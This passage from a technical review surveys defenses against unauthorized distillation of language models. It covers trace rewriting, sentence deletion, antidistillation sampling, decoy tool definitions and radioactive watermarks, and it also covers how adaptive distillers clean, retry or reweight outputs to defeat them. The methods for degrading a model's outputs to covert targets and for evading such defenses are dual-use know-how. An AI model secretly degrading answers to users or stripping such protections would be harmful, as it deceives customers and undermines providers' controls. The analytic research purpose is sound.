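| Teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (student) | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
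| Gemma-3-1b-it (student) | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

These losses are large and the teacher is barely harmed, but it is unclear what the losses are measured against. Li and colleagues describe the baseline in one place as a student distilled from the ordinary teacher, and in another as the student before any distillation. DOGe made the students worse than they started only if the second description is correct.

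They also call Gemma's 39-point loss on CommonsenseQA a roughly fivefold drop, which implies that accuracy fell from about 49% to 10%. Guessing among the test's five options would give 20%, so the student had probably stopped producing usable answers, which a distiller would notice immediately.

DOGe's training objective is less direct than antidistillation sampling's because it rewards the teacher for disagreeing with the proxy rather than for harming it. A strong teacher already disagrees with a weak student, which is why the student can learn from it. The paper's theorem that DOGe harms students assumes that pushing the teacher away from the proxy makes the teacher's text hard for other students to learn from, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

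The method is also sensitive to λ. At about three times the recommended value, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to near zero. A provider can store the old and new versions of the layer and switch between them, but any intermediate strength requires another round of training.

An AI judge found 19% to 31% of the retrained teacher's traces unnatural, depending on the test, with an average of 25%. At that rate, a distiller who read 20 traces would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one unnatural trace, although Li and colleagues conclude that most of the changes are imperceptible. In the worst example, the teacher mixes languages and inserts unrelated words before giving the right answer.

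### Rewording for people but not for students

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for changes that would hinder a student model more than a human reader. Their method, PART, edits a finished trace in two ways.

It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information, but a student gives them low probabilities, so they have a large influence on training. If the student gives the next token a probability p_y, the squared size of the push on its logits is

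(1 − p_y)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens.

With two possible tokens, this measure is 0.02 when p_y = 0.9 and 1.62 when p_y = 0.1, so by this measure the unexpected token has 81 times the effect. The researchers found that "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training.

PART also puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it. But a language model does only a limited amount of computation per token, so it needs the written steps to reach a hard conclusion. A student model that learns to write "The children pay 18" before doing the arithmetic has to guess the number.

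To make the edits with little computation, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a set of traces and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate its rewriting. Running this model adds about 4% to the computation of a teacher as large as DeepSeek's R1.

The edited traces keep most of the original content. PART's version contains close matches for 91% of the pieces of the original text, compared with 18% for a summary. In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, most participants considered PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

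PART gives modest protection. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, a math competition, after training on PART's traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the original traces, a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems. This student is much larger than those in most other tests of such defenses, so the result may better indicate how PART would affect a serious distiller.

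### Having a second model rewrite the reasoning

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a more aggressive approach, in which a second model rewrites the whole trace. In the simplest version, the provider tells the second model to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the answer. Rewriting can also plant a watermark.

The researchers also automated the search for a better instruction by having another model propose new ones over five rounds, based on how well earlier ones had worked. They scored each candidate by training three small proxy students on 100 rewritten traces and measuring how much accuracy the students lost. The winning instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that non-specialists would find hard to follow.

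A gradient-based version works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. It shifts each token's embedding in a direction that raises a proxy student's loss, then replaces the token with the real one nearest to the shifted embedding, leaving the final answer unchanged. This targets the student's training more directly than the written instructions do, but it required more computation and did less damage. The researchers leave open why it did less damage, but many small shifts may disappear when the software rounds them to real tokens.

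The table shows the results of the winning instruction on GSM8K, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The sizes are numbers of parameters.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher before | Teacher after | Student, original traces | Student, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 120 billion | 88.8 | 91.6 | 57.7 | 8.6 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 88.8 | 89.3 | 57.7 | 23.6 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 88.8 | 88.1 | 57.7 | 30.2 |
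| 120 billion | 120 billion | 93.5 | 93.3 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

The first row was the main experiment, and it makes the method look better than it should. The teacher became more accurate because a rewriter 17 times its size corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to use as the rewriter, so the last two rows are more realistic. In those rows, the student still lost 27.5 and 34.6 points, while the teacher lost less than one. Dao and colleagues measured this student at 43.5% before distillation, so training on the rewritten traces seems to have been worse than no training in all four cases, although the two groups' tests may differ in other ways.

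The reason the method works is less clear. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in the same obscure style from the start, the student learned almost as much as from ordinary traces. They conclude that the teacher must reason normally first and a rewriter must then degrade the result. But the small teacher may just have followed the style instruction badly.

Rewriting takes far more computation than PART's edits. If the rewriter is as large as the teacher and the new trace is about as long as the old one, the provider uses roughly twice as much computation per trace. The customer also waits longer, because rewriting cannot start until the teacher has produced text to rewrite.

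An AI judge gave the rewritten traces an average of 3.83 out of 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, close to the originals' 4.01. DOGe's traces scored 2.40 and antidistillation sampling's 2.71. But the instruction is meant to make the text hard for non-specialists, and an AI judge is a poor substitute for them. A student trying to learn from the solution or a customer trying to check it would probably rate the rewritten trace much lower.

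### Changing a few sentences to avoid notice

A distiller who notices a defense can respond to it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore limits the provider to changes that are hard to detect, and proposes deleting a few important sentences instead of altering the whole trace.

The proposed method, TraceGuard, builds on research showing that a small share of sentences, called thought anchors, have an unusually large influence on a model's final answer. In these sentences, the model often makes a plan or expresses doubt. Finding them properly takes a lot of computation, so TraceGuard instead looks for sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm" and deletes up to k of them. It needs no proxy student and doesn't change the teacher's answers.

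With the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, the student's scores were as follows.

| Maximum deletions per trace | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 49.1 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 45.3 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

At its strongest setting, TraceGuard removed 35% of the tokens on MATH and 27.5% on MMLU, which is no longer a small change. Still, antidistillation sampling had to lower the teacher's accuracy on MATH from 66.9% to 53.7% to hold the student's accuracy to a similar level, 15.5%. Deleting random sentences did much less damage than deleting the ones TraceGuard chose.

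One variant uses the teacher's attention patterns to find the anchors, which takes more computation. It did not lower the scores of any of three students on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test. The keyword version also fails if the teacher doesn't use the expected words.

The deleted sentences can add to the substance of the solution, although the researchers argue that they don't. In the ticket example, without "Wait, children pay half", the trace gives two prices for the children's tickets and no reason to prefer the second. Someone checking the work would have to find out which is right.

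The evidence that TraceGuard is hard to detect is mixed. On MATH, its traces stayed much closer to the originals in wording and meaning than those from antidistillation sampling. A distiller doesn't have the originals to compare against, but it can measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Average perplexity was 3.27 for undefended traces, 3.65 to 4.47 for TraceGuard's, and 2.71 to 2.97 for antidistillation sampling's. TraceGuard therefore moved the average further from normal, although perplexity varied more widely among antidistillation sampling's traces.

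A distiller could also have an AI judge rate the traces, which doesn't require the originals either. On MMLU-Pro, the judge rated undefended traces 4.42 out of 5. The rating fell to 3.67 with up to 10 deletions by the attention-based variant, and to 1.96 with 30. The mildest setting of antidistillation sampling lowered it to 1.89, so the variant's advantage over that method depends on making few deletions.

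The paper supports its preference for few deletions with a mathematical bound. If a trace has k separate deletions, the divergence between altered and ordinary traces is at most

k × m × log(1/γ),

where m is the number of preceding tokens that influence each new one and γ is the lowest probability any token can have. For k = 10, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, the limit is about 69,000, which is far too high to rule out detection. The evidence also adds up over a dataset. For n independent traces, the divergence is n times that of one trace, so a change too subtle to see in one could be obvious in 10,000.

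### Comparing simpler edits

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine settings of simpler defenses under identical conditions. The teacher, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, answered 10,000 prompts, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the edited answers. The table shows one setting of each kind of defense. HumanEval+ tests programming, and the last column gives the share of correct MATH-500 answers that the teacher lost.

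| Defense | Student on MATH-500 | Student on HumanEval+ | Teacher's loss on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 24% |
| Cutting answers at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 13% |
| Showing only the final answer | 31.4 | 93.9 | 84% |

Most of the defenses hurt the teacher's users more than the student. When the provider falsified 30% of the answers, users lost almost a quarter of the correct math solutions, but the student's score fell by only 1.2 points and its conversational quality fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Paraphrasing broke some of the teacher's code, lowering its HumanEval+ score by 9% to 12%, and gave no protection.

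Jiang concludes that rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning also preserves its value for training. The trace-rewriting results seem to contradict this. However, Jiang instructed the paraphraser to keep the content correct, whereas the trace-rewriting researchers searched for an instruction that harmed students. Their main students were also weaker models that had more to learn from the traces.

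Distillation may not have improved the math performance of Jiang's student model. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after distillation with no defense, but Zhang and colleagues measured the same model at 71.2% before distillation. Their testing methods may differ, but if distillation did not improve the student, there was no gain for a defense to remove.

The figures for showing only the final answer are also odd, because removing the explanation from a correct response should leave the answer correct, yet the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The removal step probably lost or changed many answers, or made the teacher answer without reasoning first. The student's score of 31.4% may therefore be due to training on wrong answers as well as to the lack of reasoning.

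### Altering responses for suspected distillers

At least one provider has built decoys for distillers. The source code of Anthropic's Claude Code, which leaked in 2026, contained fabricated tool definitions and a feature that summarized reasoning. A tool definition gives a model the name, purpose and inputs of a program it can use. A student trained on records that include fabricated definitions could learn to call tools that do not exist. The decoys need not make an honest developer's results worse, as long as Claude does not try to use the fabricated tools. The code does not show how much this harmed any student.

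The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions: subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive to make them less useful for distillation, improving detection, and sharing information between companies.

The main objection is that some suspected customers are honest. The agencies' warning signs include maximum usage from a new account, but a start-up moving its product to a new model can show the same pattern. If the defense lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, a wrongly suspected customer who asks 1,000 questions gets about 100 extra wrong answers. Researchers who test models are especially likely to be wrongly suspected because they send large batches of difficult questions, and they might then publish scores that are too low.

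The newer defenses DOGe, PART, trace rewriting and TraceGuard all try to leave the final answer unchanged, so a wrongly suspected customer should still get a correct result. Ding and colleagues keep the answer unchanged for this reason. This works well for a customer who needs only the answer, but less well for one who reads the reasoning to learn from it or to find a mistake.

It also does not help much where the provider already hides the reasoning. Such a provider can make its summary of the reasoning vaguer, but any other change affects the work the customer is paying for. In a coding task, a subtly worse answer could be a program with a hidden bug. The experiments with the four newer defenses did not test such changes. The closest evidence is Jiang's test with falsified answers, in which users lost far more than the student did.

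Telling customers about the changes would let them object, but it would also warn distillers, who already check the quality of the answers they collect. Because the measure depends on secrecy, an honest customer whose answers are changed by mistake can't get the mistake corrected, whereas a customer whose account is blocked can appeal.

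## Whether degraded outputs hold up against attackers who adapt

A distiller who receives altered text can clean it, ask the same question again, or keep training the student afterwards. Libon and colleagues reviewed antidistillation sampling, DOGe, PART, trace rewriting and TraceGuard, and the main tests of these defenses did not let the distiller do any of these things.

These omissions favor the defense. With one request per prompt, every response the defense spoils stays in the training data. Uncleaned text contains junk that a short program could delete. And a student that starts worse may catch up during reinforcement learning.

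Libon and colleagues point to earlier defenses with the same weakness, such as the subtle changes that artists make to their pictures to stop image generators from copying their style. These defenses worked against attackers who didn't adapt, but failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling, which makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens that should harm a student. They used the models from the original study and 5,231 GSM8K problems. They chose five strengths of the defense at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. In the original test, the stronger of these settings left the student worse than it had been before distillation.

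The defense often makes the teacher repeat itself at length, because a word that has appeared several times in a row becomes likely to appear again. Deleting the repetitions required no extra requests and no knowledge of the defense, and it raised the student above its starting level at all five strengths of the defense. When GPT-4o mini also deleted stray tokens, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher had. GPT-4o mini could only delete text, so it could not have added reasoning of its own.

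Some other kinds of cleaning failed. Removing every token to which the student assigned a very low probability made the results worse, and discarding traces with wrong answers barely helped.

The researchers then let the distiller repeat questions that the teacher had answered wrongly. With the total still fixed at 5,231 requests, this helped little, because every repeat meant skipping another question. But with twice as many requests, the student almost fully recovered at the defense's three mildest strengths. The same repeats hardly changed a student trained on ordinary text, which suggests the repeats mainly undid the defense's damage.

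The number of requests a fair test should allow is debatable. Libon and colleagues propose giving the distiller as many as an honest user would need to get correct answers. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, a user needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts per problem, which comes to about 7,500 requests for the whole set. The true number is higher because the teacher fails repeatedly on some problems. With this allowance, the student nearly recovered at the stronger settings of the defense too. Strengthening the defense is therefore partly self-defeating, because honest customers have to retry more often, which makes a distiller's retries stand out less.

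This assumes that people can recognize a wrong answer. They can when a problem has an answer key or a program has tests, but they often can't when the task is an essay or an open research question.

In another version of the experiment, the distiller could also choose how the teacher's answer began. Fixing a single ordinary word at the start raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points. With enough requests, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at all five strengths of the defense. The fixed opening made the rest of the answer more predictable, which left the defense fewer places to change the text. Providers can stop users from setting the opening, as Anthropic has, but DeepSeek still allows it.

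Extra requests stopped helping at much stronger settings. At one of them, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems even with 16 attempts at each, so few customers would pay for it.

### Distillation as a game

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, worked out how each side should respond to the other. They give every answer y to a prompt x a value v(x, y), which measures how much training on it would help the student. The provider chooses which version of the teacher to release, and the distiller then chooses how much weight to give each released answer. The payoff is

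V(ε, ρ) = min over π_rel, max over π_eff, of the average of v(x, y) when y is drawn from π_eff.

Here π_rel is the released teacher, and π_eff is the mix of released answers the student effectively trains on. The provider must keep the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between π_rel and the original teacher, π_ref, at or below ε, which limits the loss of quality. The distiller must keep the divergence between π_eff and π_rel at or below ρ, which limits how selective it can be. When ρ = 0, the student gives every answer equal weight, as in most earlier tests.

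The main theorem gives each side's best response when the other side's choice is fixed:

distiller: π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) e^(ηv(x, y))

provider: π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(−λv(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the limits ρ and ε determine the strengths η and λ. The distiller should give more weight to valuable answers, and the provider should make them rarer. If η is 0.5 and three traces have values of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are proportional to e, 1 and 1/e, so the best trace gets 67% of the total weight and the worst gets 9%.

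One way to estimate v is to calculate how much training on an answer would reduce the student's loss on held-out problems. Antidistillation sampling approximates the rule we get by putting that estimate into the provider's formula. The distiller has an advantage because it can calculate v with its actual student, while the provider has to rely on a proxy.

The researchers also propose a cheaper defense. It treats an answer as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than a proxy student does. The provider's formula then becomes

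π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−γ) π_P(y | x)^γ,

where π_P is the proxy and γ sets the strength. This is called a Product of Experts, or PoE, and the software applies it one token at a time. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the proxy gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then γ = 0.65 produces about 0.56 and 0.44. The released teacher writes more like the weaker model, which leaves the student less to learn.

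The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the same teacher and student as in the Libon experiment. The last column compares the time the teacher takes to write its answers.

| Test | Defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, reweighted | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93 |
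| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85 |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points, the equal-weight student's by 23, and the reweighted student's by only about 5. Libon and colleagues likewise found roughly equal losses for teacher and student after cleaning. Allouah and colleagues did not allow repeated requests or rewriting, so a distiller who combined these with reweighting could do at least as well as the reweighted student.

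The 2-point difference between the defenses in the reweighted column is within the margin of error. PoE is faster, though, and its reasoning is easier to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded how well a reader could verify each step and gave high marks to more of PoE's traces on both tests.

Reweighting did more than filter out obviously damaged traces. A filter that discarded traces with unexpected foreign characters or long repetitions raised the equal-weight student's score by only 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for PoE. The reweighted student, trained without the filter, scored another 13 to 16 points higher. Libon and colleagues may have gained more from cleaning because they removed only the damaged part of each trace and kept the rest.

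Antidistillation sampling was also hard to set up. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a smaller model from the same family and left the strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. After they readjusted the strength, reweighting still raised the student's accuracy from 40% to 52%.

### Adaptive tests by the defenders

Some developers have tested their own defenses against attackers who adapt. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes tests against one distiller who paraphrases the rewritten traces and another who gives more weight to the most informative steps in them. Paraphrasing made the student model worse, and the researchers conclude that their defense withstands both attacks.

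Allouah and colleagues examined the project's published GSM8K training data and found a simpler explanation. The rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. If the reported results come from these traces, the defense mostly deleted the reasoning, and a paraphraser had almost nothing to restore. The student's score of 8.6% would then be unsurprising, since the same student model scored 3.4% in Allouah and colleagues' own tests after training on questions and answers without reasoning.

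Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, make the teacher reason in an unhelpful style. They record the teacher's activations while it writes normally and while it writes in a given style, and average the difference between them. Adding this difference to the activations during later requests pushes the teacher toward that style. The software picks one of four styles for each suspicious request: informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression, a wrong path that the teacher later corrects, or dense jargon.

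With a 12-billion-parameter teacher, this lowered the accuracy of four students by about 6% to 12% on math tests. An older paraphrasing program did not restore their accuracy. But Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, made the traces easy to learn from again by rewriting them in plain language, using a generic instruction that did not mention the four styles. The rewriter was slightly larger than the teacher, so this doesn't prove that a much weaker model could repair a frontier model's reasoning, though rewriting a solution is usually easier than finding one.

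### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues trained the student on the altered text without modifying it, then applied reinforcement learning (RL). They used antidistillation sampling at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The main student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they repeated the two milder settings with Llama-3.2-3B as the student and a larger teacher. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500 before and after RL.

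| Text used for distillation | Qwen before RL | Qwen after RL | Llama before RL | Llama after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher reduced by 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher reduced by 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher reduced by 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For Qwen, the gap closed at 10% and 30% and remained only at 86%, where the teacher was nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give providers a false sense of security.

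However, distillation on unaltered text raised Qwen's final average by only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone. The defense had almost no benefit to remove, so the equal final scores are weak evidence that reinforcement learning overcame it. The best evidence comes from Minerva Math, where distillation added about 2.5 points to the final score and the gain was nearly the same with unaltered text and with both milder settings.

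Distillation did help Llama, by 3.6 points, and in that case the defense worked. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on altered text scored 5.6 and 6.5 points below the one trained on unaltered text, and also scored below the student with no distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students trained on altered text may simply have had a worse teacher, but concede that the defense can sometimes work.

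The claim that reinforcement learning easily breaks this defense is therefore better supported for one small model than for models in general. The evidence from cleaning and reweighting is stronger, because distillation clearly helped the student in those experiments. None of the three studies combined these methods with reinforcement learning. A distiller who cleaned the text first might have avoided the loss seen with Llama.

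### Whether a useful answer is always useful for training

Both Jiang and Javaheri et al. argue that defenses acting on single responses face a more basic problem. A student model learns to produce good responses, which are what customers pay for. An answer complete enough for a user would also be complete enough to learn from, so making it less useful to the student would make it less useful to the user.

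The argument is strongest when the customer needs the working itself, as in a mathematical proof. A program also has to contain the full solution in order to run. Jiang thinks the code itself contains the reasoning, which would explain why removing the explanations did not lower the student's coding score. But the student was already a capable programmer, so it may not have learned much about coding with or without the explanations.

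It is weaker when the user needs only a result. Someone who wants the price of five tickets can use the number "42" without seeing the calculation. On GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues' student scored 3.4% after training on bare answers and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On MATH, the gap was much smaller, 11% compared with 12% to 16%.

Hiding reasoning that a user doesn't need can therefore hurt a distiller much more than the user, at least on some tasks. The answers still have some value for training, though. Jiang suggests that a student model could learn to write its own reasoning with the correct answers as a guide, and reinforcement learning can use them to check the student's answers.

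The argument also leaves out the form of the information. A student can learn more easily from one trace than from another that contains the same facts, which is why PART moves conclusions ahead of the steps that support them. But if all the facts are there, a rewriting model can often restore a better form, as one did with Ngo and Chattopadhyay's styles, so this kind of protection lasts only as long as rewriting is difficult or expensive.

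Refusing a whole subject is another exception. Javaheri and colleagues cite Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block cybersecurity requests and reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve the hacking skills of the rival's own model. Such a block doesn't affect customers who never ask about security, but it greatly hinders honest security researchers. A provider may accept that drawback for dangerous subjects, but it can hardly refuse ordinary mathematics and programming, because its customers want help with them as much as distillers do.

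### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can reply that a defense may be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop distillation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe theirs as a low-cost deterrent that makes collecting and cleaning the data more expensive. A banned distiller knows immediately that it needs new accounts, but one that receives altered text may pay for months of data before discovering that the student model learns poorly. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that such defenses can prevent distillation, but they agree that measures such as summaries can make distillers do extra work.

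The extra work may not cost much. Asking GPT-5.4 mini every question twice would have added only $173 to the cost of Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Javaheri and colleagues consider processing the text cheap compared with reinforcement learning. A distiller can also develop a cleaning method once and reuse it, even on text it collected earlier. The provider cannot better protect answers it has already sold.

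More requests could matter because they give the provider more chances to notice the distiller. In a campaign the size of Alibaba's, the risk of losing accounts may deter a distiller more than the price of the requests.

The extra computing time a provider needs depends on how many customers receive altered text. On problems like those in GSM8K, using antidistillation sampling for every request would almost triple computing time, while using it for 1% of requests would add about 2%. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method needs little extra computation, but they too intend it only for suspected distillers.

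The result therefore depends on how reliably the provider identifies distillers. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the training responses or fewer, the student models did about as well as with unaltered text. The damage became pronounced only when they altered at least 75%. A distiller who gets half of its data through accounts the provider does not suspect could therefore lose almost nothing, even without cleaning the rest.

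## Statistical watermarks that carry over into a student model

A provider can watermark its model's responses to all users by slightly biasing the choice of words. A student model trained on enough of these responses picks up some of the bias, and the provider can later look for it in a suspect model. Researchers call this inherited trace radioactivity. Unlike altering responses only for suspected distillers, watermarking doesn't require the provider to identify distillers before they have collected much data.

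### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the teacher generates each token, the provider's software hashes the last k tokens (the window) together with a secret key. It uses the result to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list for that position, and all other tokens are red. The software then adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token and samples as usual.

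The bias multiplies a green token's odds against the red ones by e^δ. Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06, and "Sydney" is the only green token among the plausible ones. With δ = 2, the weight of "Sydney" rises to 0.06 × 7.39 = 0.44. After rescaling, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.32 and "Canberra" 0.65. The same bias does no harm when the choice is between "big" and "large". A smaller γ and a larger δ make the watermark detectable in shorter texts, but they can also distort the text more.

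The green list changes with the window, so the teacher doesn't overuse any particular word. To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the list at every position and counts the green tokens. Unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. If it contains g, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. With γ = 0.25, a text of 100 tokens with 50 green ones gives z = 25 / 4.33 = 5.8.

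Analysts usually use the normal curve to convert z into a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least this high. For this example, the curve gives about one in 250 million, while the exact binomial calculation gives about one in 15 million. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the z-test raised more false alarms than its stated rate. The difference could matter in an accusation, and the exact calculation is easy to run.

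### How a student learns the bias

The student learns many separate preferences, such as slightly favoring one word after a particular pair of tokens. It has no access to the key and doesn't learn the hash function. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the green lists of different windows are unrelated, so a preference learned after one window doesn't carry over to another. The bias appears only after windows that occurred in the marked training text.

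Window length therefore matters a great deal. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 windows of one token but about a billion of two. Each longer window appears less often in the student's training data, and fewer of the windows in a later test will have appeared there at all.

Sander and colleagues measured this with student models trained entirely on watermarked text. They tested the green-list watermark and one by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, which uses a key to control the random draw of each token. The table shows typical p-values after scoring 30,000 of the student's tokens.

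| Window | Green-list watermark | Aaronson and Kirchner's watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 tokens | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The watermarks were about equally detectable in the teacher's own text with two tokens and with four. A provider that checks only its own outputs could therefore choose a watermark that barely carries over into student models.

Gu, Li, Liang and Hashimoto (*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, 2023) deliberately trained student models to produce watermarked text. The students could learn to write strongly marked text, but they needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distort the text less. The watermarks that customers are least likely to notice are therefore also harder for providers to pass on to a student.

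### Testing a suspect model

A student's bias is much weaker than its teacher's, so the provider has to score many more tokens. With γ = 0.25, a student whose share of green tokens is s reaches z = 4 after about

T = 3 / (s − 0.25)²

tokens. An innocent model would score that high about once in 32,000 tests.

| Green tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,200 |
| 27% | 7,500 |
| 26% | 30,000 |
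| 25.2% | 750,000 |

Halving the excess of green tokens over the 25% expected by chance quadruples the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark. In one of Sander and colleagues' experiments, testing 10,000 tokens from a student trained only on marked text gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², which corresponds to roughly 30% green tokens.

These calculations assume that every scored token is independent evidence, but tokens in repeated phrases are not. Suppose an innocent model writes 1,000 tokens, and 100 of them are the same token after the same window. If that token happens to be green, and a quarter of the other 900 are green as usual, the total is 325 and z is 5.5, because the test has counted one chance result 100 times. The test must therefore score each combination of window and next token only once.

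A suspect model can also produce a false signal by copying its prompt. The provider usually prompts it with marked text, which already contains many green tokens, and language models tend to repeat phrases from their prompts. The test therefore also skips windows that have already appeared in the text the model can see. Sander and colleagues ran the test on models that had never trained on marked text, where the average p-value should be about 0.5. With both rules, it was 0.46 with open weights and 0.42 through an API. Without the rule against copying, it fell to 0.053 with open weights and below 10⁻³⁰ through an API. The API result would have looked like overwhelming evidence that the developer had trained on marked text.

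Even with these rules, the test suits only watermarks that bias individual tokens. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for WaterMax in a case where the test should have found nothing. Two versions of the green-list watermark gave unremarkable p-values of 0.93 and 0.76.

How the provider runs the test depends on its access to the student. If the student's weights are public, the provider can feed marked text from the teacher through the student and check which token the student predicts at each position. This recreates the exact contexts in which the teacher favored green tokens. With only API access, the provider has to ask the student questions and score the answers. It can reduce noise by scoring only tokens that follow windows common in the teacher's marked text. In one test, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹²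 after 75,000 tokens.

The test is also stronger if the provider has logs of the text the distiller collected. Sander and colleagues trained Llama-1-7B on 100,000 instructions and answers written by Llama-2-chat-7B, about 14 million tokens, and varied how much of this text carried a watermark. They set the watermark's parameters to γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a window of two tokens.

| The provider's access | Marked share of training data | p-value |
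|---|---|---|
| Weights and logs | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| API and logs | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Weights only | 10% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| API only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The API tests scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 10,000 requests. Logs were useful even when they contained mostly other customers' text. With open weights and 5% marked data, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶ when only one in 20 of the logged responses had gone into the student.

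These results suggest that a provider could have strong evidence in a real case. Anthropic has logs from the accounts it attributed to Chinese laboratories, and some of those laboratories publish their models' weights. However, the student in the experiment went through only one stage of fine-tuning on a small dataset. A laboratory's training set would be much larger and more varied, and the provider might not know which subjects to test. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text and tested it in five languages, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only about 0.01 in the weakest language.

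The watermark was also easier to detect when the student learned the text more thoroughly. Training for three passes over the data instead of one lowered the typical p-value from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻³³. Q-LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on to a compressed copy of the student, raised it from 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹. Students with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters gave almost the same result.

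### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The green-list watermark favors all green tokens equally, including some that a student would hardly ever write. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and colleagues instead estimate which tokens will leave the strongest trace in the student. They reuse the mathematics of antidistillation sampling, but aim to make the student recognizable rather than less accurate.

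They use a proxy student to estimate how training on each token would change a student's preference for green tokens. Let q(v) be the proxy's probability for token v, and let L be the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens at that position. By the reasoning behind antidistillation sampling, training on v raises L by an amount roughly proportional to

∇log q(v) · ∇L.

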